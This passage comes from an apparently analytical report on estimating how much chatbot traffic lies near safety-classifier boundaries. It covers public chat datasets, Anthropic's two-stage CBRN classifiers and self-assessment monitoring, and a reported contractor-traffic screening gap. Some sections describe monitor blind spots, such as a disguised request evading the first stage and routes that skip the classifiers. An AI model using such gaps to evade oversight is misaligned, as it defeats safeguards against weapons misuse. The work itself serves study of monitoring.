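These figures assume that the researcher draws each request separately. Drawing whole sessions of m requests multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between requests in the same session. With m = 40 and r = 0.2, the factor is 8.8, so the required sample grows from 192,000 requests to 1.7 million. Drawing single requests at random from the whole log avoids most of this increase.

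Every request must also have a known chance of selection. Hicke and Tomlinson took about 1,000 Copilot conversations from each day, which suits a study of trends but gives a conversation on a quiet day a better chance of selection than one on a busy day. To compare light and heavy users, they drew about 250 people at each level of activity, from one active day to 50 or more, so heavy users make up a much larger share of the sample than of the real population. Averages from either sample need weights to describe ordinary traffic.

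Few teams can label 192,000 requests by hand. A cheaper method sorts the traffic by classifier score and labels a larger fraction of the high scores. Suppose 10,000 of a million requests score above 0.1. A researcher labels 1,000 of these and finds 200 borderline requests, then labels 4,000 of the other 990,000 and finds one. The estimated total is

10,000 × 200/1,000 + 990,000 × 1/4,000 ≈ 2,250

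or about 0.22% of the traffic. Without the weights, the researcher would report 201 out of 5,000, or 4%, which is 18 times too high.

The weak point of this method is its reliance on a single hit among the low-scoring requests. Three hits there would raise the total to about 2,740. The novelist's question about the ex-wife, which divided ten invented reviewers, scored only 0.06 and would fall in this group, so a researcher who labels only high-scoring requests would miss it.

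Labelling errors matter more when borderline requests are rarer. Suppose 0.05% of requests are borderline, and a labeller, human or model, correctly marks 90% of them but wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, the labeller marks 450 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The measured rate is 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate.

A researcher can subtract the expected false marks, but only if they know the labeller's error rate very precisely. If they assume that it wrongly marks 0.05% of requests when the real figure is 0.1%, they will estimate that 0.106% of requests are borderline, still about twice the true share. Checking all 1,450 marked requests by hand is safer because it removes the false marks, but it can't recover the 50 borderline requests that the labeller missed.

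### What the public records contain

Much of the public research on real chatbot use draws on a few collections from 2023 and 2024. *WildChat* (Zhao and colleagues) contains chats from people who agreed to their publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free demonstration of the open chatbot Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a free service where visitors compare the answers of different models. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels 10,166 opening messages from the Vicuna demonstration.

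| Record | Period | How the researchers found harmful content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI's Moderation tool and Detoxify, an open classifier | 6.05% of user messages by Moderation, 8.12% by Detoxify, 10.46% by at least one |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | OpenAI's Moderation tool | 5.4% of conversations contain a flagged message from the user or the model |
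| ToxicChat | March to April 2023 | Four researchers, after an automatic filter | 7.10% of opening messages |

Such rates depend heavily on who took part. Zhao and colleagues applied the same Moderation tool to several collections. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 items from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, which consists of conversations that users chose to share. People are unlikely to share conversations that embarrass them, while a free service without accounts, like WildChat's, may attract such conversations. Zhao and colleagues warn that anonymity may have drawn in more toxic content, and that links on Reddit may have brought in users from particular communities. The rate in ordinary traffic probably lies between these extremes, but these records aren't enough to tell where.

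The rate varied greatly between models, even on one website. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B contained a flagged user message, compared with 22.8% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates from these counts, and elsewhere in the data they found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted. A few persistent users could account for much of the difference. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which reanalysed 777,453 English conversations from the collection, describes them as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start.

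The flagged content also differs from what the newest safety classifiers are built to detect. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that Moderation flagged were sexual. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 62% of flagged conversations were in the sexual category, and self-harm appeared in 863 conversations, or 0.09% of the collection. The other categories in these counts are harassment, hate and violence. None of these categories is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the overall rates are almost no help in estimating how much traffic lies near the boundary of a biology safeguard such as Fable 5's.

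Disagreement between two moderation tools is a poor sign that a request is borderline. In WildChat, Moderation and Detoxify both flagged 3.73% of user messages, and exactly one of them flagged another 6.7%. Zhao and colleagues checked examples from the second group by hand and found that most were toxic, so the disagreement mostly came from one tool missing toxic content that the other caught. The amount of disagreement also depends on the tools' thresholds, and the team had set Detoxify's at only 0.1.

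Automatic tools can miss most of what people would label harmful. On the ToxicChat messages that people had labelled, 84% of Moderation's flags were correct, but it found only 12% of the toxic messages. It would have given a toxicity rate of about 1% on that traffic, where the researchers found 7%. Zheng and colleagues also found many harmful conversations that the tool had not flagged, so they expected their 5.4% to be too low. Missed cases therefore push the published rates down, while the selection of users pushes them up, and the two errors may not cancel.

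ToxicChat's labels come from a version of the two-stage method. Lin and colleagues first scored 7,599 messages with Google's Perspective tool and treated the 4,668 lowest-scoring ones as harmless without reading them. In a trial, this filter would have missed one of 48 toxic messages, a small loss when counting toxic messages. The loss could be larger when counting borderline requests, because those are identified by disagreement between readers, and nobody read the messages that were filtered out.

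More recently, Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that WildChat does not represent typical use. They used a version that runs to July 2025 and contained 2.5 million conversations after cleaning. In the later months, they found many prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation, and they restricted their main analysis to conversations before September 2024. By the end of the study period, text generation made up 55% of tasks in WildChat and 12% in Copilot, while looking up simple facts made up 17% in WildChat and 49% in Copilot.

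Removing the templated prompts makes sense in a study of human habits, but it would be a mistake when estimating the share of traffic in the band near the boundary, because programs also send production traffic and a classifier has to score their requests. A million near-identical translation requests may all lie far from the boundary or just beside it, and either case would change the share considerably.

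Researchers sometimes remove difficult requests before sampling. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 478,498 English WildChat conversations, excluded immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or too ambiguous to classify, and then sampled 100,000 of the rest. These exclusions suit a study of unnoticed failures in everyday use, but anyone who reused the sample to count borderline requests would greatly undercount them.

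### Concern scores in Clio

A company can avoid most of these selection problems by sampling its own traffic. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for doing this. Clio uses language models to summarise conversations, group similar ones into clusters and title each cluster, so that analysts can study patterns without reading individual chats. For a comparison with Anthropic's safety classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample from Claude.ai a concern score from 1 (least likely to show concerning behaviour) to 5 (most likely).

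They then compared each cluster's average concern score with the fraction of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

The clusters where the two measures disagreed were the most informative. Besides the résumés and Dungeons & Dragons statistics mentioned earlier, the classifiers flagged innocent programming questions related to security and conversations about choosing profile pictures. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues treat the concern scores as correct and count these as possible misses by the classifiers. Some of the unflagged role-plays may instead have been borderline, and the cluster's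 average score isn't enough to tell whether they were.

Averages also hide disagreements inside a cluster. Suppose the classifiers flag 10 of 100 conversations and the model gives high concern scores to 10 others. The two measures match for the cluster as a whole but differ on 20 conversations. The correlation of 0.71 therefore does not measure how often the classifiers and the model agree on individual conversations.

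Tamkin and colleagues compared the model's scores with human ones on 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84. Half of those conversations came from traffic that the safety systems had flagged, so the sample contained many clear contrasts between harmless and harmful, which make a high correlation easier to reach. Ordinary traffic has far fewer such contrasts, and counting borderline requests depends on fine distinctions in the middle of the scale.

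The published results exclude business customers and people who use Claude through the API, whose requests may be quite different. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is of little use for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also cannot determine what a user intends, which is often the deciding question for a dual-use request.

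Cost is a much smaller obstacle than getting access to the logs and labelling them accurately. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. At that price, the 192,000 items needed to measure a rate of 0.05% would cost about $94.

### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from October 2025, a rare example of prevalence figures for production traffic that use both users and messages as units. They cover three kinds of mental-health concern:

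| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some messages belong to more than one category, so the three categories together make up between 0.05% and 0.09% of messages.

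Small shares can still mean many people. Out of every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000.

The figures for emotional attachment also suggest clustering. If such messages were spread randomly across users, the share of users affected would be roughly the share of messages multiplied by the average number of messages per user. At an average of 20 messages a week, 0.03% of messages would affect about 0.6% of users, but OpenAI found 0.15%. Unless the average user sends only about five messages a week, a small group of users must each be sending several of these messages.

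OpenAI calls the figures its best estimates and says they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. At rates this low, a modest change in the labelling rules can double or halve the result.

A message can be sensitive without being close to a boundary. An open statement of suicidal intent, for example, is easy to recognise, and clinicians would agree that it needs a supportive response. The range of 0.05% to 0.09% therefore describes how often a difficult subject arises. Borderline messages within that subject could be much rarer, although the range may leave out some that the detection system missed.

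OpenAI also measured disagreement between experts. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental-health situations, and agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of comparisons. If they used the two labels equally often, they would agree by chance in half of comparisons, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. Because the experts judged the model's responses and OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations, multiplying their disagreement rate by the share of sensitive messages would not give the share of borderline requests in ordinary traffic.

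OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation. ChatGPT now keeps short notes on such signs in rare high-risk cases. The update gives no new prevalence figures, but it implies that someone labelling single messages would put some of these requests in the wrong category. Researchers can still count individual requests if labellers see what came before.

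### When the raters disagree

Finding borderline requests, which informed people disagree about, requires several raters per item and a record of every vote. Many datasets keep only the final label. In *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, three people labelled each sampled prompt-response pair as violating the policy or not. The benchmark used the majority label, which is the same whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

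Even the full votes would not show how often borderline requests occur in practice, because MLCommons paid companies to write the prompts. Each of its two main sets has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazard categories. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use prompts from real users, partly for privacy reasons. They also concluded that their raters needed clearer instructions, so some of the disagreements were probably due to the instructions rather than the prompts.

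With only three raters, honest mistakes can outnumber real disagreements. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are borderline, and each rater is equally likely to answer or refuse them. On the other 99,900 requests, each rater makes a mistake 2% of the time, independently of the others. The table compares two rules for calling a request borderline:

| | Three raters, any split vote | Ten raters, at least three on each side |
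|---|---|---|
| Borderline requests found | 75 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Easy requests wrongly included | 5,874 of 99,900 | 86 of 99,900 |

Only about 1% of the split votes reflect a borderline request under the first rule, compared with about half under the second. Collecting ten ratings for every request would be expensive, so a researcher could start with three and collect seven more only where the first three raters disagree. That takes about 342,000 ratings instead of a million, but it misses the 25 borderline requests on which the first three raters agreed. Real mistakes are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because several raters can misread a misleading phrase in the same way. Discussion among the raters or a specialist's review would catch some of these shared errors.

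ToxicChat comes closest to measuring this on natural requests. Its four annotators first labelled the same 720 messages and agreed 96.11% of the time. The disagreement rate of just under 4% overstates the share of borderline traffic, partly because the messages came from an early public demonstration in which 7% of them were toxic. Some disagreements must also have been slips, and a detailed company policy might have settled some of the others, since the annotators applied only a general definition of undesirable content.

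Agreement is also high in large part because many messages are obviously harmless. If 7.2% of messages are toxic, two people who assign labels at random in those proportions agree 87% of the time. If 96.11% is the rate for pairs of annotators, kappa is about 0.71. That is higher than the 0.55 reported earlier for prompts that a strong classifier had misclassified, but the difference is smaller than the raw percentage suggests. People disagree about a substantial part of the messages that are harder to label.

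For the rest of the dataset, two annotators read each message, and the team discussed every conflict until it agreed. This produces cleaner labels for training a classifier, but the published labels then omit the disagreements that someone studying the boundary would need.

Some labelling schemes offer a middle category instead. NVIDIA's Aegis has "needs caution", and Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's family of safety classifiers, has "controversial". With a middle label, raters don't have to call a doubtful case safe or unsafe, but the label's meaning varies. One rater may use it for a mildly harmful request and another for a request with too little context, even if both would agree with their colleagues about the right response.

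The share of borderline items depends strongly on what enters the dataset. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding risky accounts on a large social platform. Its main test set follows the distribution of accounts that the system processes in production. Of 1,000 accounts, 596 were Black (risky), 250 were Gray (borderline) and 154 were White (benign). The 25% Gray share is much higher than the rates for chatbots, but it counts whole accounts, each with its profile, posts and reports from other users. Since 60% of them are risky, these accounts are unlikely to be a random sample of the platform, and earlier checks had probably already flagged them as suspicious.

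The Gray label also records what the platform did with an account, with a random human re-check, so it doesn't show how many reviewers disagreed. Gray accounts were hard for the models to identify with confidence. With the threshold set so that 95% of the accounts it flagged as Gray were Gray, the team's model found only 19% of the Gray accounts, compared with 71% of the risky ones at the same precision. An automatic system that counts only the borderline cases it identifies with high confidence would therefore miss most of them.

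## Reading flag and escalation rates from deployed classifiers

A company that runs a safety classifier has a score for every request it screens, so it could directly compute the share of requests near the decision boundary. Anthropic has published flag rates instead. A flag rate is the share of traffic that scores above a threshold, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining requests scored just below it. Two-stage classifiers are more informative because they have two thresholds, and their two flag rates show how much traffic falls between them.

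### How a two-stage classifier sorts traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 by detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The system scores exchanges (a request together with the answer so far) because some answers look harmless without the question. Anthropic's example is an answer about using "food flavorings", the user's code for chemical reagents.

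The first stage is a linear probe. As Sonnet 4.5 generates text, it computes many internal numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds the results to get the log-odds that the exchange is harmful. A running average over the tokens prevents one odd word from triggering a flag. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes the internal numbers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

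If the probe's log-odds exceed a first threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The final score combines the two:

final log-odds = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × second classifier

The system flags the exchange if this exceeds a final threshold. The invented exchanges below use a first threshold of −3 and a final threshold of 0.

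| Exchange | Probe | Second classifier | Final | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | −9 | Not run | None | Passes |
| Homework on enzymes | −1 | −5 | −2.80 | Escalated, then passes |
| Safe storage of a toxic chemical | −1 | 1 | −0.10 | Escalated, then passes narrowly |
| Request for a nerve agent recipe | 3 | 6 | 4.35 | Escalated and flagged |
| The same request in disguise | −4 | Not run (would give 7) | None | Passes |

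The escalation rate here is three in five and the flag rate is one in five. Of the two exchanges that were escalated but not flagged, the chemical storage question is close to the final threshold and the enzyme homework isn't. The disguised request would have had a final score of 0.95, enough for a flag, but it never reached the second stage, so it counts as neither escalated nor flagged.

In this system, subtracting the flag rate from the escalation rate gives the share of exchanges that the probe escalated but the combined score did not flag. If both stages used the same score, this would be the exact share of traffic between the two thresholds.

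### A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode, so it scored production traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. That is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags per million exchanges, or one flag for every 110 escalations.

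The 5.45% in the middle is almost certainly far too high as an estimate of the borderline share. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't lead to a refusal, so a developer can set a low threshold. In an earlier two-stage system, which escalated about 10% of traffic, the team set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. Most of the traffic such a threshold flags could be ordinary chemistry and biology questions that the second classifier clears easily.

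The escalation rate also depends on the compute budget. In the earlier system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage used 0.33 and the second, running on 10% of traffic, used 0.10. The first stage therefore made up 77% of the total, as Cunningham and colleagues report. In the newer system, the probe uses almost no compute, so the total is about 0.055, or one eighth of the earlier 0.43. This matches the eightfold reduction they report, which is a useful check on both escalation rates. Doubling the escalation rate would therefore nearly double the newer system's compute, but would have added only 23% to the earlier system's.

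The middle share also depends on the classifier. It was almost 10% in the earlier system and 5.45% in the newer one, although the newer one flagged slightly more traffic (0.050% versus 0.036%). The new first stage is a much more plausible explanation for this drop than a sudden fall in difficult requests.

### Limits on the band share

The two rates set an upper limit on the share of traffic near the final threshold. An exchange can have a final score near that threshold only if the system escalated it, so the share is at most about 5.5%. The rates set no useful lower limit, because every flagged exchange could score far above the threshold and every cleared one far below it.

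Two invented services with identical published rates show how wide the remaining range is. The counts are per million exchanges, with the final threshold at 0:

| Final log-odds | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Not escalated | 945,000 | 945,000 |
| Below −4 | 54,000 | 20,000 |
| −4 to −1 | 450 | 30,000 |
| −1 to 0 | 50 | 4,500 |
| 0 to 1 | 40 | 300 |
| Above 1 | 460 | 200 |

Both services escalate 5.5% of exchanges and flag 0.05%. Service A has 90 exchanges within one unit of the threshold (scores from 0.27 to 0.73), or 0.009% of its traffic. Service B has 4,800, or 0.48%, which is more than 50 times as many.

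A researcher could narrow the range by making an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose both stages used one score, and the share of traffic above a threshold fell by a constant factor with each unit of log-odds. Between the two thresholds it falls by a factor of 110. If the thresholds are G units apart, the share within one unit of the final threshold is

0.05% × (110^(1/G) − 110^(−1/G))

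| Distance G between the thresholds | Share within one unit of the final threshold |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23% |
| 5 | 0.11% |
| 8 | 0.06% |

These shares are between one and five times the flag rate, and all are far below 5.45%. But the assumption may well be wrong, because harmful requests could form a separate cluster at high scores, as they do in service A. The true share would then be lower. Both invented services fall outside the range in the table.

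The way developers train a probe can also change how much traffic falls in the band. Cunningham and colleagues consider two exchanges that begin with the same harmless words, but only one later turns harmful. Each training label covers a whole exchange, so the shared opening is labelled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that opening towards 0.5. The team avoided this by giving very little weight in training to tokens that the probe already scores as harmless. With ordinary training, many harmless openings could get mid-range scores, and the same traffic would seem to contain far more borderline material.

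### What the older figure of 0.38% measures

The obvious figure for the previous generation of these classifiers is a 0.38 percentage point increase in the refusal rate, reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The paper compared Claude with and without the classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. The difference was not statistically significant.

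Cunningham and colleagues describe the same number as "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic" and compare it with their own 0.05%, but the 0.38% is an increase in refusals and the 0.05% is a flag rate. A flag rate counts every exchange on which the classifier acts, including those the model would have refused anyway, which an increase in refusals leaves out. If a classifier flags ten requests and the model alone would have refused seven of them, the flag rate counts all ten, while the increase counts three.

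The increase is also very noisy. An extra 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is 19 refusals. If the model alone refused 3% of conversations and the two measurements were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.34 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.05 points. By contrast, if a classifier flagged 19 of 5,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its flag rate would be about 0.2% to 0.55%, clearly above zero.

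A better comparison is available within the newer paper, where Cunningham and colleagues give production refusal rates for four systems:

| System | Production traffic refused | Traffic sent to a second stage | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | No second stage | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | No second stage | 150 |
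| Earlier two-stage system | 0.036% | About 10% | 27.8 |
| Production-grade system with probe | 0.050% | About 5.5% | 3.5 |

The newest system's refusal rate would be an 87% cut from 0.38%, but it is a 32% cut from the last generation's 0.073%, and it is higher than the rates of the two systems before it. The newest system's larger advantages are in cost and, according to the team's red-teaming, resistance to attacks.

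These rates partly reflect thresholds the developers chose. They set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the public collection described earlier. On production traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. WildChat overstated their production refusal rates by factors of about 1.4 and 2.6, which fits the suspicion that it attracts riskier conversations than ordinary use does. The size of the error depends on the classifier, so no single correction converts a WildChat rate into a production rate. Because the developers aimed for a low refusal rate, the low rates they measured are weak evidence that few requests are hard to judge.

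### A rate for one subject

All of these systems are designed to detect only CBRN content. A borderline request about breaking into a bank's network, stalking a former partner or hurting oneself could still receive a very low score. The 0.05% is therefore not the share of all Claude requests near a safety boundary, or even the share that at least one safeguard blocks. Fable 5's broader biology safeguards also need to be measured separately.

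A service with several classifiers has a combined flag rate between its highest single rate and the sum of the rates. If three classifiers flagged 0.05%, 0.10% and 0.20% of requests, the combined rate would be between 0.20% and 0.35%, depending on how often they flagged the same requests.

Flag rates over all traffic also understate how often people who work on the monitored subjects are flagged. Suppose 1% of requests concern chemistry, biology or nuclear science, and nearly all flags fall on them. An overall flag rate of 0.05% is then about 5% within that group. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did, so escalations are probably concentrated in that group too.

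Tests on synthetic data can't supply the missing rates for each subject. Anthropic reports that its nuclear weapons classifier correctly judged all the harmless synthetic exchanges in a test and almost 95% of the harmful ones, and it describes nuclear conversations as rare. But a classifier that makes no mistakes on harmless test examples could still make many in production. If it were tested on 300 such examples, for instance, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate would be 1%, which is 20 times the production flag rate of 0.05%.

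Other companies' escalation rates may not be comparable, because their first stages can check for different things. Cunningham and colleagues explain that OpenAI's two-stage system starts with a quick classifier that checks whether the content is about biology at all. Its escalation rate would measure how often users bring up biology, and an ordinary question about photosynthesis could go to the second stage without looking suspicious.

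### Contractor traffic without biology classifiers

A flag rate covers only the traffic that a classifier screens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a large gap in screening, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes in detail. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging by the biological weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, which produced no classifier flags to count.

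Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message that people had sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

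For comparison, a classifier with a flag rate of 0.05% would have flagged about 66,500 of 133 million exchanges, more than 50 times the number of transcripts in the review. A transcript can contain several exchanges, but most of these conversations were short, so the difference in units probably doesn't explain the whole gap. One possible reason is that most flags from a blocking classifier fall on requests that would not be rated high risk in a later review, which would be consistent with a deliberate safety margin. However, contractors' tasks are quite unlike ordinary use, and the review covered only biological content, while the 0.05% covers all CBRN subjects. It is plausible that many flags are false positives or dual-use requests, but the comparison doesn't show how many.

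Staff read only transcripts that the model had already rated as high risk, so they would not have read a request rated in the middle of its scale. The handful of dual-use conversations is therefore not a count of borderline requests either.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a person who claims to have got around the classifiers may have found a route that skips them, without needing a jailbreak. Anyone who publishes a flag rate should therefore state which products and accounts it covers.

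### Claude Code's permission check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also uses a two-stage classifier, which automatically decides whether the agent may take an action, such as running a command, without first asking the user. On 10,000 real actions, Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 8.5% after the first stage and 0.4% after both. If nearly all of those actions were acceptable, the first stage stopped about 850 of them by mistake, and the second stage cleared all but about 40 of these.

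The pattern resembles the one for CBRN content, with a sensitive first stage and a second stage that clears most of what the first flags. But the 0.4% is the share of acceptable actions that the check blocks, while the 0.05% is the share of all exchanges, harmful or not, that the CBRN system flags. The boundary also differs, because an ordinary command may be allowed in one project but exceed the agent's permission in another. With about 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.4% is roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, so sampling error is a minor concern.

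Whether a rate is counted per action or per session matters more for agents than for chat, because an agent may take dozens of actions to complete one request. If 0.4% of actions are mistakenly blocked and the errors are independent, a session of 100 actions has a 33% chance of at least one mistaken block. The chance would be lower if errors cluster in the same sessions, as it is for flags on chat requests.

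The difference of 8.1 percentage points between the two stages is again a poor estimate of the borderline share, because it includes every acceptable action that the first stage stopped and the second stage let through, including simple mistakes by the first stage.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic system, in use since June 2026. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude's assessment covers whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. The assessment adds little computation because the model's earlier computations on the conversation are still in memory. A Chinese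 news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at less than 2% on production traffic.

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 identified 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model working from instructions, so both percentages measure agreement between two automated systems. Informed people might disagree about whether a conversation counted as a false positive is potentially harmful.

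The 1% can't serve as an estimate of the borderline share, because developers can choose the false-positive rate by moving the threshold. It does determine most of what the system flags when harmful conversations are rare. If the stronger classifier flags a share p of conversations, self-assessment flags 0.78p + 0.01(1 − p) of them:

| Share p that the stronger classifier flags | Share that self-assessment flags | Part of those flags on which both agree |
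|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 7% |
| 1% | 1.77% | 44% |

The flag rate barely changes between the first two rows, although potentially harmful conversations are ten times as common in the second. The flag rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much traffic was harmful or borderline.

A 1% false-positive rate is acceptable for this system because it works after the fact. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. A mistaken flag takes up some reviewing time but doesn't interrupt the user. A blocking classifier with the same 1% rate would wrongly stop 20 times as many conversations as one with a rate of 0.05%.

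Self-assessment found 94% of the conversations with high priority for review and 78% of all flagged conversations, so it must have found a smaller share of the rest. That share would be 74% if a fifth of the flagged conversations had high priority, and 62% if half did. The two judgments therefore differ more often on lower-priority conversations. Borderline requests may be common among these, but priority also reflects how bad the harm would be, so some may be clear but mild violations.

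The agreement also depends on the model. 凤凰网 describes a test of four model sizes in which the smallest found about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a false-positive rate of 1%. The largest model could recognise many of the violations the smallest missed, so most of the smallest model's misses are little evidence that the conversations were inherently hard to judge.

According to the same report, a customer can have a note added to the assessment instruction saying that certain security research is authorised, and Claude then stops flagging work within that scope. Some requests therefore look borderline only because the classifier lacks information about the sender. The report also says that the system traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single API customer. In a hypothetical month with a billion requests and a flag rate of 0.05%, 100,000 violations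 would be 0.01% of the traffic and a fifth of the flagged requests. Calculating the rate with and without the most active accounts would show how much they affect it.

### How to measure the band from the scores

A company with access to its own scores can avoid most of this guesswork. It should first run the classifier in shadow mode on a random sample of production traffic, without blocking any requests, because some users will reword blocked requests and try again, which adds requests near the threshold. If the system scores an answer repeatedly as the model writes it, the natural score for each exchange is the highest, because crossing the threshold once is enough to trigger a flag.

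The next step is to plot the scores in log-odds, preferably with a logarithmic scale for the counts. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, nearly all requests may fall in the first bar, and scores of 0.001 and 0.00001 look identical. Log-odds separate them. Temperature scaling also leaves the shape of the log-odds distribution unchanged, since dividing every value by 3, for example, only shrinks the horizontal axis.

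Publishing the flag rate at several thresholds then gives outsiders most of what they need, without revealing any individual request. The following figures are invented, and the classifier acts at log-odds of 0:

| Threshold in log-odds | Same threshold as a score | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.300% |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.130% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.060% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.035% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.022% |

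Subtracting the flag rates at any two thresholds gives the share of traffic in the band between them. The share within one unit of the actual threshold is 0.130% − 0.035% = 0.095%, and the share within two units is 0.278%. To choose the band's width, the company could reword a few hundred requests without changing their meaning and measure how far the scores move. If most move by less than one unit, a band of one unit on each side of the threshold is a reasonable choice.

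In a two-stage system, the second classifier scores only the escalated exchanges, so the company should also run it on a random sample of the rest. Suppose 945,000 of every million exchanges stay at the first stage. If the company checks 100,000 of these and three have final scores above the threshold, the estimate is about 28 missed flags per million exchanges, on top of the 500 that the system found. Such a sample would catch cases like the disguised request in the first table. Sending an extra 1% of traffic to the second stage would raise that stage's cost by less than a fifth.

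The scores still don't show which requests are genuinely borderline, so people have to label a sample from each side of the threshold. The labellers should apply the written policy without seeing the scores or the classifier's decisions, and the company should keep every vote. For the invented classifier above, the results might look like this:

| Log-odds | Requests per million | Labelled | Labellers disagree | Estimated borderline requests per million |
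|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 1,700 | 300 | 15 | 85 |
| −1 to 0 | 700 | 300 | 60 | 140 |
| 0 to 1 | 250 | 250 | 75 | 75 |
| Above 1 | 350 | 300 | 30 | 35 |

Of every million requests, 950 (0.095%) score within one unit of the threshold, but labellers disagree on only about 215 of these. Another 120 borderline requests fall outside that band, so the borderline requests found above −2 make up about 0.034% of all traffic.

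Requests below −2 need a much larger sample because they make up 997,000 of every million, so even one borderline request in 10,000 would add about 100 borderline requests to the total. The company could label a few hundred requests in each of the upper groups and spend most of its remaining effort on this one, adding labellers wherever the first ones disagree.

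## What happens to traffic when a developer moves the threshold

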